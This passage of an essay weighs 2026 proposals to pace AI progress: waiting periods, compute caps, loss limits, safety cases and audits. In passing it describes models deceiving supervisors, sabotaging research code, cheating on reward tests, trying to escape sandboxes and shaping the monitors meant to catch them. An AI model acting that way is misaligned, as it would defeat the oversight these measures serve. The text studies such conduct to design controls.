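Let C(t) be the capability of the best model at time t, and C′(t) the rate at which it rises. If research always uses the best model, then C′(t) = f(C(t)), where f gives the rate of progress at each level of capability. Suppose that C starts at 1, f(C) = C², and t is measured in years. Then C(t) = 1/(1 − t), which becomes infinite after one year.

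With a waiting period of length τ, the equation becomes

C′(t) = f(C(t − τ))

because progress now depends on the best model of τ ago. During the first τ after the rule starts, every model that research may use already exists, so f has only finite values to work on. Capability rises at a finite rate for a limited time, and must still be finite at the end. The same argument then applies to the next period of length τ, and to the one after that. Any date in the future is a finite number of such periods away, so capability can't become infinite by then. This holds for any f that is continuous, however steeply it rises.

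The table compares the two cases when f squares capability and the wait is three months. In the delayed case, capability was 1 at all times before the start.

| Months | Capability with no wait | Capability with a three-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 | 1.25 |
| 6 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 4 | 2.1 |
| 12 | infinite | 2.9 |
| 18 | – | 7.5 |
| 24 | – | 47 |

The wait makes almost no difference in the first few months but an enormous one by the end of the year. The delayed curve still rises steeply, though, and a model 47 times as capable as today's could still be dangerous. Real growth wouldn't become infinite even without the wait, because chips, electricity and the time experiments take would limit it. The equation is useful for showing that a delay stops the loop from feeding back on itself instantly.

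Its most doubtful assumption is that nothing gets around the delay. If 1% of the original feedback remains, adding 0.01 × C(t)² to the right-hand side, capability can again become infinite in finite time, only later. A new model might provide such feedback if its answers became training data for the next one, or if safety research using it led to a better training method. It might also generate and grade its own exercises in continued training, which annawang's rule allows. A company could also use a competitor's newer model if the rule restricted only what developers do with their own.

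The equation also leaves out people and compute. More of either would raise f over time and so speed up growth, even if the full waiting period applied to every model.

### How much delay to expect

The AI Futures Project has used a more detailed model of AI progress to estimate the effect of waiting periods. Lifland gives results for two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the group's latest model to estimate the delay to superintelligence.

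| Wait | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months | 126 days (for a 60-day wait) |

Later milestones are delayed more because each new model before them adds its own delay. Gould and Bostock still find the delays small, because researchers can keep using a deployed model that is only slightly behind. In a rougher calculation, Häggström assumes that six more generations of Claude lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point of no return, and that all progress stops during each 14-day wait, for a total delay of 84 days. If the older model keeps working at two thirds of the new one's speed, as in the worked example, the six waits add only 28 days, which is closer to the 37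 days from the detailed model.

The estimates for the longer wait assume that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement, which Lifland calls generous. A law that covered only models with "significantly greater capabilities" would presumably cause less delay. The 14-day figures assume that Anthropic keeps to its wait the whole time AI is taking over research, although so far it has promised only an experiment.

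All of Lifland's figures are medians, so "about 2 months" means that half the simulated delays were shorter and half were longer. He describes the distributions behind the estimates for the longer wait as wide and the uncertainty as high. The two sets of results come from the same group's modelling, so they don't independently confirm each other. If that modelling overstates how much AI will speed up research, it probably also overstates what a wait would achieve.

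In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would provide an extra year or two. Gould and Bostock conclude that his waiting periods would not provide that much. By their figures, each day of waiting causes 2.6 days of delay under the 14-day rule and 2.1 under the 60-day rule. If the ratio stayed near 2, a one-year delay would require a wait of about six months. Lifland and colleagues had suggested a nine-month wait in August. Lifland still thinks that the 14-day wait, if it lasts, would delay dangerous capabilities more than Anthropic's six-week delay in pretraining will, and that the practice is useful in itself.

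### A moving lag or a fixed freeze

Under a waiting period, the model that researchers may use is always somewhat out of date, but it keeps improving. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) contrasts this with a fixed freeze, under which companies choose a level of capability and never use models above it for AI research, though they can still build and sell them.

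In the worked example, a freeze might allow Model 1, but no newer model, to help with research. Every later model would then take four months to build. The table gives the month the company finishes each one.

| Model | No rule | Three-month wait | Freeze at Model 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 10 | 11 | 10 |
| 3 | 12.7 | 14.7 | 14 |
| 4 | 14.4 | 17.3 | 18 |
| 5 | 15.6 | 19.2 | 22 |

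The freeze is more permissive than a lag at first, because Model 1 can start work immediately. From Model 4 onwards it is stricter, and the difference grows with every model. The freeze removes the feedback entirely, whereas a lag only slows it. Reviewers would also get to know the one permitted model very well.

A freeze would be much harder to keep. After two years, researchers might be using a model several generations behind the one their customers use, and the temptation to cheat would grow every month. Somebody would have to decide when to raise the level, probably under heavy pressure from the companies. The level would also be hard to measure, since a company could train a model that scores badly on the official tests but does excellent research. A lag that covers every model needs only a date. elifland and romeo would ideally combine a lag or freeze with a cap on research compute,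 which would slow progress sooner.

### Many small upgrades

A company could try to avoid a waiting period by improving its model in steps too small to trigger one. annawang's rule prevents this by comparing each checkpoint with the last model to complete its wait. Suppose a gain of five points on some index triggers the wait, and each monthly checkpoint is three points better than the one before. Researchers may use the first checkpoint at once, but the second is six points better than the last model to complete its wait, so it has to wait too. The company still gets some benefit from staying just below the threshold, but it can't accumulate a large gain without a wait.

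Applying the wait to every checkpoint, however small the gain, would remove even that benefit. With a 60-day wait and monthly checkpoints, two would normally be waiting at any time, and researchers would always use a model about two months old. This is close to what the AI Futures Project assumed in its estimates. But reviewers would have to examine twelve checkpoints a year rather than perhaps three or four. They could reasonably focus mainly on the largest changes, as long as they also tested the total change since the last full review.

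A company could also keep using an old, permitted model and make it much more useful for research by improving its harness, meaning the tools and instructions around it. This creates no new weights to register, and none of the three rules clearly covers it.

### Safety work that needs the newest model

A strict wait could also hold back safety research. To find out whether a new model deceives its supervisors, researchers have to study that model, not the old one. The new model may be better at spotting faults in code or watching over other agents, too. Anthropic's 14-day rule allows all such work from the first day, while annawang's allows tests of the new model but not its use as a research assistant, even for safety projects. In an emergency, an auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident, for example if a harmful model is already doing damage and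 a newer one could stop it.

The stricter rule is reasonable because using the new model to design safety measures is also risky if the company doesn't yet know whether the model is trustworthy. A model that acts to avoid detection could do the most damage by helping to write the software that monitors it.

Allowing safety work also makes it harder to keep capabilities research out. Teaching a model to follow instructions honestly makes it both safer and more useful, so a team could describe the same experiment as safety or capabilities research. Under Dean and Larsen's definition, it would count as capabilities research. This would prevent companies from relabelling capabilities work as safety work, but it would also keep the newest model out of some of the most valuable alignment research. A sensible compromise would be to allow the new model in safety projects that an auditor has approved,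 and keep their results from training teams until the wait is over. Keeping the results separate would be hard to enforce, because people in the same company talk to one another.

### What reviewers could do with the time

Two weeks is enough for a lot of testing if the tests are ready beforehand. Reviewers could give the new model realistic research tasks and look for hidden flaws in its code, or check whether it behaves differently when it seems unobserved. They could also let it try to escape from a sealed copy of the company's systems.

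Rare sabotage is harder to find. Suppose a model inserts a flaw into one in every 1,000 pieces of research code. To have a 95% chance of catching at least one, reviewers must examine about 3,000 pieces and recognise any flaw they see. If one expert can examine ten pieces a day, finishing within a 14-day wait takes more than twenty experts working every day. A 60-day wait reduces that to five, and a 90-day wait to three or four. AI reviewers could examine far more, but the most capable one available might be the model under suspicion.

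Some faults take more than two weeks to find, however many people are looking. annawang expects more capable models to have more such problems, involving long tasks, memory or swarms of agents, and would therefore lengthen the wait over time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which is longer than a 60-day wait and not much shorter than a 90-day one. The assessment covered a whole company rather than one model, but outside reviewers starting from scratch on a single model would probably face some of the same delays in getting data and interviews.

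Companies could save time by starting tests on checkpoints while training continues, but the results would be partly out of date because the last stages of training can change how a model behaves. The 14-day rule would also add no delay for a company that already spends two weeks testing each model before its researchers adopt it.

Anthropic's commitment sets a minimum number of days but no test that the model must pass before it joins the research. annawang mentions an alternative, a wait that lasts until the developer meets some condition, which would make it a safety gate. Amodei's proposed law would address this separately, by letting the government block the internal use of a model that poses an unacceptable risk to the public. Without that power or a similar rule inside the company, reviewers could find a serious fault on the thirteenth day and the model could still start work on its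 successor on the fifteenth.

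## Limits on research compute and on capability steps

A company that keeps its newest model out of capabilities research for 60 days can still spend as much as it likes on research with the previous one. Other proposals limit the research itself, or the size of the next step in capability. Nobody can adjust capability directly, so every proposal limits a proxy for it. The main proxies are the chips a company uses for research, how well its models predict text, and the evidence that its models are safe.

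### Capping the compute used for capabilities research

Dean and Larsen proposed in November 2026 that AI companies publish how they use their computing power, have an independent auditor check the figures, and then move chips from capabilities research to other work.

1. **Logging.** The company records every job that runs on its chips, including how long it ran, on what type of chip and who started it. For research jobs, it also records the code and datasets. For jobs that run a finished model, it records which model, how much text the model processed and whether the results later fed into training. If an agent started the job, the log identifies the agent and links to any further jobs.
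2. **Classification.** Chips differ in power, so the company converts all the hours into one unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100 chip. AI tools and staff then sort the jobs into those that help make models more capable and those that don't. The company also estimates how many chips sat idle.
3. **Disclosure.** Perhaps every two weeks, the company publishes the share of compute that went to each use, its methods and an estimate of its errors. It also describes about 30 projects that it did not count as capabilities research, chosen at random, with bigger projects more likely to come up.
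4. **Audit.** An outside auditor verifies the disclosure.

Checking the random sample takes little work, but it catches mislabelled capabilities research only if someone recognises the project from its description. If a tenth of the compute labelled as other work is really capabilities research, a sample of 30 would include at least one mislabelled project about 96% of the time. If only 2% is mislabelled, one sample would include such a project less than half the time, but six fresh samples over three months would do so about 97% of the time.

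Dean and Larsen illustrate the proposal with an invented company, before and after it moves its chips.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Other research, including safety | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Most of the freed chips would serve customers, so the company could earn more while it slowed down. This makes the proposal easier to accept than a pause, at least until a rival releases a better model and customers leave.

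Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably not enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use it to set up a more lasting policy. They also say they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

The cap depends heavily on what counts as capabilities research. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that the simplest definition would cover everything an AI company does. This definition would be hard to evade, but it would also restrict safety research and leave fewer chips for customers, whose access spreads knowledge of what the models can do. They therefore allow some exemptions, and accept that their definition will sometimes count harmless work as capabilities research, since missing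 actual capabilities research is worse. They ignore activities that use little compute, because even an idea developed without any chips normally needs a lot of them to test.

### How much compute affects speed

A cap on research compute achieves little if researchers can make as much progress with fewer chips. In a simulation based on the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress, a tenfold cut in a company's research compute slowed progress about sixfold, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. Research compute here means compute used for experiments, AI researchers and final training runs, and the simulation cut all three by the same proportion.

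The slowdown is less than tenfold because better methods partly make up for the missing chips. Let E be all the effective compute that has gone into the company's best model, T the computing power it spends on training each year, and S the efficiency of its methods. The proportional growth rate of E is then

g = T × S / E

When T falls tenfold, g falls tenfold at once. After that, S keeps improving while E hardly grows, so g recovers until it matches the growth rate of S. But S also improves more slowly than it would have, because the company can run fewer experiments. The lasting slowdown works out as

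N = (r × 10^β)^(1/(1 + β))

where r is the factor by which research effort falls, and β measures how quickly further improvements become harder to find. If r is 4 and β is 1, N is the square root of 40, or about 6.3. If improvements never got harder to find, N would be only 4. If they got harder extremely quickly, N would be close to 10, since the company couldn't replace the missing chips with better methods.

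The sixfold figure compares the cut with holding compute constant rather than letting it grow as it does now. It also assumes the cut comes when AI is already doing much of the research. A cut two years before AI automates coding gives a slowdown of about fivefold. Most of the uncertainty is about how fast methods are improving today. The estimate of how much research depends on experiments came from polling AI researchers. The model also assumes that a company can keep improving the same AI indefinitely, so the slowdown would be larger if some advances require training a new one from scratch.

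By the same relationship, cutting capabilities research from 64% of compute to 15% would slow it about threefold. Progress that would otherwise take six months would take about 18 months, and a year's progress would take about three years.

A cap on the share of compute used for research also loosens as the company grows. Suppose its total compute triples every year. After about 16 months, 15% of the new total equals 64% of the old one, so the company has as much research compute as it had before the cap. It can also do more research within the rules by buying more chips. To keep slowing progress, a cap would have to tighten over time or limit the amount of research compute instead of the share.

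In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (November 2025), Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker model how slower growth in compute would affect the length of task that AI agents can complete. Task length and compute both grew exponentially from 2019 to 2025. They assume that task length depends on training compute and algorithms, and that algorithms improve because companies use compute to improve them. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of task length is proportional to the growth rate of compute. If compute grew half as fast, task length would eventually take fourteen months to double instead of seven. Using OpenAI's projections of its own compute, they find that AI would complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability seven years later than the old trend suggests.

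That result would make compute limits very powerful, but the model excludes by assumption the software-only intelligence explosion that many supporters of pacing fear. Later events also fit the model poorly. The length of tasks AI systems can complete has been doubling faster, and METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's recent acceleration.

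Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, has since given more reason to doubt so close a link. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports his view that algorithmic progress has outpaced growth in raw compute. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网, 2026), a Chinese news report, adds that many took far fewer. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses 10^26 operations as its threshold for a frontier model, so a limit that applied only above that threshold would have missed most of them.

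This is a strong argument against limiting the size of single training runs, but a weaker one against Dean and Larsen's cap, which also covers the experiments that lead to better algorithms. Kaplan himself says compute may still be the most important resource in AI research. His account does suggest that a given amount of compute will achieve more each year, which is another reason a fixed cap would become less restrictive over time.

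### What pretraining loss measures

Instead of limiting what goes into research, developers could limit how good a model gets at the task on which they first train it. In pretraining, a model reads a vast amount of text and learns to predict each next token, a word or piece of a word. Its loss is a measure of how badly it predicts text that it hasn't seen before:

loss = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

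Here p₁ is the probability the model gave the first token before seeing it, p₂ the probability it gave the second, and so on. Suppose a model gives probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2 to the three tokens that actually come next. The negative logarithms are 0.11, 0.69 and 1.61, so the loss is their average, 0.80. A perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, here about 2.2, so the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 2.2 equally likely tokens. Researchers also call the loss log-perplexity.

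Small differences in loss can go with large differences in ability. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives OpenAI's loss figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A later model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. If OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical probability of 37%, GPT-4 40% and the later model 47%.

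OpenAI measures this on its internal source code, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Private code is a sensible choice because a model is less likely to have been trained on it, but outsiders can't repeat the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of such data. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's curve is an artefact of the measurement, though the blog expresses doubt about this.

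### OpenAI's proposal for common limits

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published these figures on 22 November 2026 to start a discussion about shared limits. He acknowledges that they give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands, but thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that most of the methods in modern AI draw on intelligence that comes from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. If he is right, progress at prediction is the main thing to monitor.

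Pachocki proposes that developers agree on shared limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and cross each one only after people's ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. For example, they might agree not to train a model with a loss below 0.70 until their monitors catch 99% of planted sabotage attempts. A limit of 0.70 is plausible because he expects further transformative abilities at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. He also thinks that many fundamental advances in pretraining could come in rapid succession as soon as 2027.

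Each limit would be a temporary ceiling. A series of them would limit the rate of progress, but that rate would depend on how quickly monitoring improved. Progress would barely slow if researchers reached each monitoring milestone in a month, but it could stop for years if they got stuck on one.

Larsen and colleagues report that Pachocki himself named several difficulties. Loss is hard to compare between companies, it doesn't show what a model can do, it ignores later stages of training, and nobody knows how low it can go. Comparison is hard partly because companies can split text into tokens of different lengths. If one company's tokens average four characters and another's average five, a loss of 0.9 per token is 0.225 per character for the first, while a loss of 1.0 is 0.2 per character for the second. The second model therefore predicts better despite its higher loss per token. Larsen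 and his co-authors think an outside body could fairly easily make a single dataset for testing every company's models.

Altman called Pachocki's post the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while. Cotra also welcomed it and called perplexity a natural measure for many kinds of pacing rules.

### Kaplan's reply

Less than two weeks later, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He supports shared measures but finds three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss.

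The most serious problem is that loss doesn't measure what a model learns from reinforcement learning after pretraining. Kaplan showed this with OpenAI's models, scored on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

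A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal reports the same pattern in Anthropic's models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical losses, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

OpenAI's longer record gives even more reason to doubt a limit based on loss alone. According to Don't Worry About the Vase, pretraining changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. A limit just below GPT-4's loss would therefore have allowed nearly all of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025. It would constrain OpenAI now, because the company's pretraining has improved quickly since GPT-5.3.

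Kaplan also objects that a company could easily evade the limit, since some changes in training make the loss worse without making the model any weaker. Larsen and colleagues agree that this is a problem. They propose that competent auditors read the training code and datasets, and give the model a little extra training to bring out any abilities the company has hidden. They expect auditors to notice blatant cheating, but think it may often be unclear what counts as cheating, since a company might have good reasons for changing how it trains its models.

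Finally, a limit on pretraining could push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks carries a greater risk of misalignment. For example, a model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat on them. According to 凤凰网, Anthropic has thousands of training environments for this stage and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This is the most worrying of the three drawbacks because, even if every company obeyed the limit, it could do harm by making them rely more on their riskiest method.

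Besides loss, Kaplan would track the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies to verify the results for models that outsiders can't use. These measures could work alongside Amodei's waiting period.

The two proposals are more similar than the headlines suggest, because Pachocki had already asked for limits based on "other measurements" as well. Kaplan's list covers more of what matters, but his measures are harder to calculate. METR's estimates of Anthropic's acceleration varied widely depending on the method, while anyone with the model and the dataset can compute a loss to several decimal places.

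Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points to another of Anthropic's concerns, that companies could use the time under a limit to find better ways to train models. Suppose a limit holds loss at 0.75 for a year while researchers work out how to reach 0.65. When the limit loosens, the next model can make the whole jump at once, so reviewers face one very large change instead of several small ones. Larsen and his co-authors call this stored-up progress an overhang, and warn that somebody could also leak or steal it. They would add limits on research into better pretraining methods. Even so, they support Pachocki's proposal as it stands, because an overhang does net harm only if the harm from the later rush outweighs the benefit of the time gained.

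### Making each step depend on safety evidence

Loss limits and compute caps slow both safe and unsafe models. A safety gate lets capability rise only when a developer can show that the next step is safe enough. The developer usually does this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. Regulators have long asked operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms for safety cases.

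A developer might argue that a new AI model could not sabotage the company's research without being caught. The developer would need evidence that monitors see everything the model does and recognise sabotage, and that staff can stop the model in time. To show with 95% confidence that the monitors miss fewer than 1% of attempts, the developer would have to plant about 300 attempts, and the monitors would have to catch them all. A critic could still object that a clever model's own attempts would look different from the planted ones.

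Amodei includes this approach in the common safety standards he wants and in his proposal to let the government block the internal use of a dangerous model. Anthropic's pretraining delay is a rough version of it, since the company will extend the delay if its safety work falls short. The approach is appealing because each developer has to wait only until it solves the safety problems.

The AI Futures Project, where Larsen and Lifland work, is sceptical. Larsen and colleagues consider a promise to write a viable safety case easier to game than a loss limit, because a loss limit at least involves a concrete number. Dean and Larsen add that a rule, including a safety standard, slows AI development only if it reduces an input, such as compute or labour, or makes developers use their inputs less efficiently.

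Supporters could reply that slowing down isn't the goal if the evidence is good. The disagreement is about whether anyone can currently tell good evidence from bad. Even the safety researchers who compared proposals for *TASTE* at first agreed only slightly more often than they would have by chance, and a safety case for a frontier model would be much harder to judge. The developer also writes the case, knows the model best and loses money while reviewers hesitate. If reviewers can't say in advance what would make them refuse, a safety case is likely to become a formality.

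Capping the size of each step would make the approach stricter. A rule might allow a gain of at most five points on a capability index for each approved safety case. If a proper review took four months, capability could rise by no more than 15 points a year, compared with the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3. Companies would then have a reason to speed up reviews, which is good if they pay for more reviewers and bad if they rush the existing ones.

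### How the mechanisms compare

| Mechanism | When progress slows | What people measure | Main room for misreporting | Effect on safety work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on research compute | Soon after chips move to other work | Hours of chip use | How the company labels each job | Frees chips for it, but research that also raises capability counts towards the cap |
| Limit on pretraining loss | When a model nears the limit | Prediction of unseen text | Training choices that worsen the score but not the model | Little direct effect, but may encourage riskier training |
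| Safety case | When a developer can't meet the standard | Tests, and an argument that connects them | Which tests the developer runs and how it interprets them | Rewards it directly |
| Waiting period | Gradually, as each new model waits | Days since training ended | Unrecorded use of the new model | Allows testing, but may keep the new model from assisting in safety research |

The cap on compute acts soonest, because experiments slow down as soon as researchers have fewer chips. In the simulation, progress is slowest immediately after the cut and then partly recovers. Waiting periods do little at first and have more effect later. According to one group's modelling, even a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by only about four months. The same group expects a one-year delay from the 15% cap, but the two estimates are only roughly comparable because they don't measure exactly the same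 event.

All of these rules can create an overhang. Under a compute cap the company could switch its chips back to research overnight, and under a waiting period it has stronger models that it isn't yet using. Raising a limit gradually is therefore safer than abolishing it on a set date.

A compute cap combined with safety cases looks better than either alone. The cap keeps progress slow while nobody knows how to judge the evidence in a safety case, and the safety case ensures that somebody examines each model before the next step. Loss is most useful as an extra measurement. It is easy to report, and a sudden fall would be a sign to auditors that a company had found a much better way to train models, even if its compute use hadn't changed.

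### Who could check

Checking a compute disclosure resembles a financial audit. A company with 100,000 chips has 33.6 million chip-hours available in two weeks, so its logged hours, including idle time, should add up to that. An auditor who knows how many chips the company owns and rents can spot missing hours, but someone who understands AI research has to judge whether the company has labelled the hours correctly.

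Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough when a company has strong reasons to cheat. Executives might lie, staff might hide things from executives, or managers under pressure might gradually interpret the rules more generously without anyone deciding to deceive. With additional safeguards, Dean and Larsen think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of the company's total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%. That is a large error for enforcing a cap, but it is too small to hide a return to 64%.

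They also want companies to report through a channel where false statements carry penalties. They would start with the safety framework that SB 53 requires, and move later to financial reports or a regulation with serious penalties. A chief executive who is legally responsible for a number has good reason to make sure it's right, so the rule would probably also lead companies to check themselves more carefully.

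Safety cases and capability tests need evaluators who can use the models, including ones the public never sees. METR had such access when it assessed Anthropic. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published report, but METR had the right to say that it had done so and whether important findings depended on the missing material. METR could also share its main conclusions about risk freely. Readers therefore know what METR concluded and roughly how much of the evidence they can't see. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it, so better access wouldn't remove that uncertainty.

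The assessment took eleven weeks, so outsiders who start afresh each time couldn't verify a disclosure every two weeks. Evaluators who work inside the company permanently could, because they would already know its systems and staff. Anthropic has committed to giving evaluators this kind of access. But evaluators who depend on a company for their access, and see its employees every day, may become reluctant to criticise it. Rotating them and paying them from a common fund would help.

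The White House Accord on Super Intelligence could provide a basis for such checks across the industry. President Trump and six AI companies signed the voluntary agreement in late September 2026 (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal controls, internal and external audits, and scrutiny by company boards. Altman has said that the companies also agreed to set safety standards and best practices, and that discussing perplexity could further those goals.

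The accord's audits could check compliance with a compute cap or a loss limit if the companies agreed on one. But a company can leave a voluntary agreement when the limit becomes burdensome, and an external audit provides little assurance if the company can choose a lenient auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a giant loophole in the deal and asks who audits the AI auditors. Desai's firm sells AI assessments, so it has an interest in the answer, but the question is fair. Financial auditors work under professional standards and can lose their licences, but nothing comparable yet exists for people who certify that frontier models are safe. The White House has been considering whether to turn the accord into binding regulation.

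## What slower change costs and whether competitors allow it

A company that agrees to slow down may lose sales or fall behind its competitors, and it will probably keep to the agreement only while it can tolerate those losses. The public also gets useful technology later. If progress accumulates while a limit is in force, it may arrive suddenly when the limit ends. Limits on a single agent's memory have smaller drawbacks, and sometimes even make the agent more accurate.

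### Delayed benefits and lost sales

Suppose that advanced AI will eventually prevent a tenth of all deaths. About 60 million people die each year, so a one-year delay would mean 6 million deaths that AI could have prevented. The world population is about 8 billion, so if the delay also cut the chance of AI killing everyone by one percentage point, it would save 80 million lives on average. On these figures, the delay saves more lives than it loses if it reduces the risk by more than 0.075 percentage points.

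People disagree widely about how much risk a delay would remove. Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone within the next three years. (Mechanize, a start-up that wants to automate jobs, sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) If he is right, a delay now would mostly postpone the benefits. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that never developing superintelligence would be worse than even a moderate risk of extinction. That is an argument against stopping permanently, and it is much weaker against a two-year delay.

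How much revenue a company loses depends on the type of limit. Delaying a release means losing sales. Making the company's own researchers wait to use a new model loses few, because the company can sell the model in the meantime. A cap on research compute may even raise revenue at first, since the freed chips can serve customers. The bigger loss comes later, if a rival that didn't slow down has a better model to sell. Companies would therefore avoid much of the lost revenue if they all slowed down together.

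### Who pays for more safety research

Safety research and paying customers compete for the same chips. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models how a single company divides its compute. The company starts with AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and works towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed it uses 50% of its compute for capabilities research, 5% for safety research and 45% for customers, and finishes in 18 months. Its total compute doubles every six months.

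On the way, a catastrophe could come from a model already in use or from the training of a stronger one. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both dangers from then on. If H is the danger added up over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is

P = 1 − e^(−H)

At full speed P is 75%, which makes H about 1.39. The 75% is a judgement from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, not an estimate from data. The value of safety research is also a judgement, and Gan sets it so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce P to 40%.

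The model then lets the company take compute from its customers, as long as they lose no more than 11.5% of the services they would have had over the 18 months, or about two months' worth.

| Plan | Share of compute for safety research | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 5% throughout | 75% |
| Constant increase | 15% throughout | 58% |
| Two stages | 26% for about the first year, then 5% | 52% |
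| Twelve stages | More than a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% |

The best plan roughly halves H. Slowing down early works better than slowing down later because knowledge gained early protects against everything that follows, and because customers lose less while the models are still relatively weak. If the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead, the same plan cuts it to 14%.

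None of these plans delays AI progress. The fall from 75% to 51% therefore supports moving chips from customers to safety research early, not slowing down. In the model, slowing down becomes worthwhile when customers have already given up a lot. If customers are allowed to lose 69% of their services, taking compute only from them reduces the probability to 30%. Cutting capabilities research as well reduces it to 21% and delays progress by less than three months.

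The choice also depends on how much a company already spends on research. In the model, capabilities research becomes the cheaper source of extra safety compute once it exceeds 64% of the total. Gan calculates from Anthropic's accounts that at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than serving paying customers. That suggests the company should slow its research before it rations customers any further. But the 73% includes serving free users and staff who use the models for other work, so the research share could be below 64%.

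The model leaves out rivals and uses a deadline in their place. In the main version, safety knowledge never goes out of date, although a method that controls one AI system may fail on a much stronger one. The danger also ends when the AI reaches the top of the scale, which seems very optimistic.

### The rebound when a limit ends

Opponents of limits often warn of an overhang, in which unused chips and ideas pile up and cause a sudden jump once the limit ends. According to AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, a limit on training compute leads to such a jump only if progress can catch up with where it would have been and either the limit ends suddenly or companies evade it.

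Suppose a limit stops all progress for 12 months. The table measures capability in months of normal progress since the limit began.

| Month | No limit | Progress resumes at the old speed | Companies catch up in three months | Limit rises at twice the old speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 15 | 3 | 15 | 6 |
| 18 | 18 | 6 | 18 | 12 |
| 24 | 24 | 12 | 24 | 24 |

If companies catch up in the three months after a one-year pause, they make 15 months of progress in that time, five times the normal speed. If they only resume at the old speed, the delay is permanent. AI Impacts expects an outcome between these two. A company learns from each training run how to do the next, so a run of 10^28 operations would be easier if it had done one of 10^27 a year earlier. A company that has been held back also has less revenue, weaker AI tools for its researchers and probably less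 money from investors.

AI progress is more likely to catch up fully after a limit ends if researchers can keep improving their methods while it lasts. A cap on research compute also restricts that work, so researchers should have fewer improvements waiting to be used when it ends.

Some of the rebound happens while the limit is still in force. In Gan's model, a company that halves the share of compute it uses for capabilities research would finish 7.5 months late if its total compute stayed constant. Because its compute doubles every six months, it finishes only 4.1 months late. By the same formula, a one-year delay would require cutting capabilities research from 50% of compute to less than 8%.

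A late rush could be worse than the steady progress it replaced. AI Impacts argues that time is more useful for safety when models are close to being dangerous, because researchers then have better models to study and a clearer idea of what they are dealing with. Gaining a year in 2026 would not be worth losing a year just before superintelligence, unless people used 2026 to build the monitoring and legal powers they would need later.

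A gradually rising ceiling deals with much of this. In the last column of the table, companies make up all the lost progress but never move faster than twice the normal speed. A rate limit that stays in force does the same automatically, because it forbids the jump. Neither helps if the limit ends suddenly, for example if a court strikes it down or a government panics about a foreign rival and repeals it. A law that has to end on a fixed date should therefore specify what replaces it.

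### Why rivals make it hard to slow down

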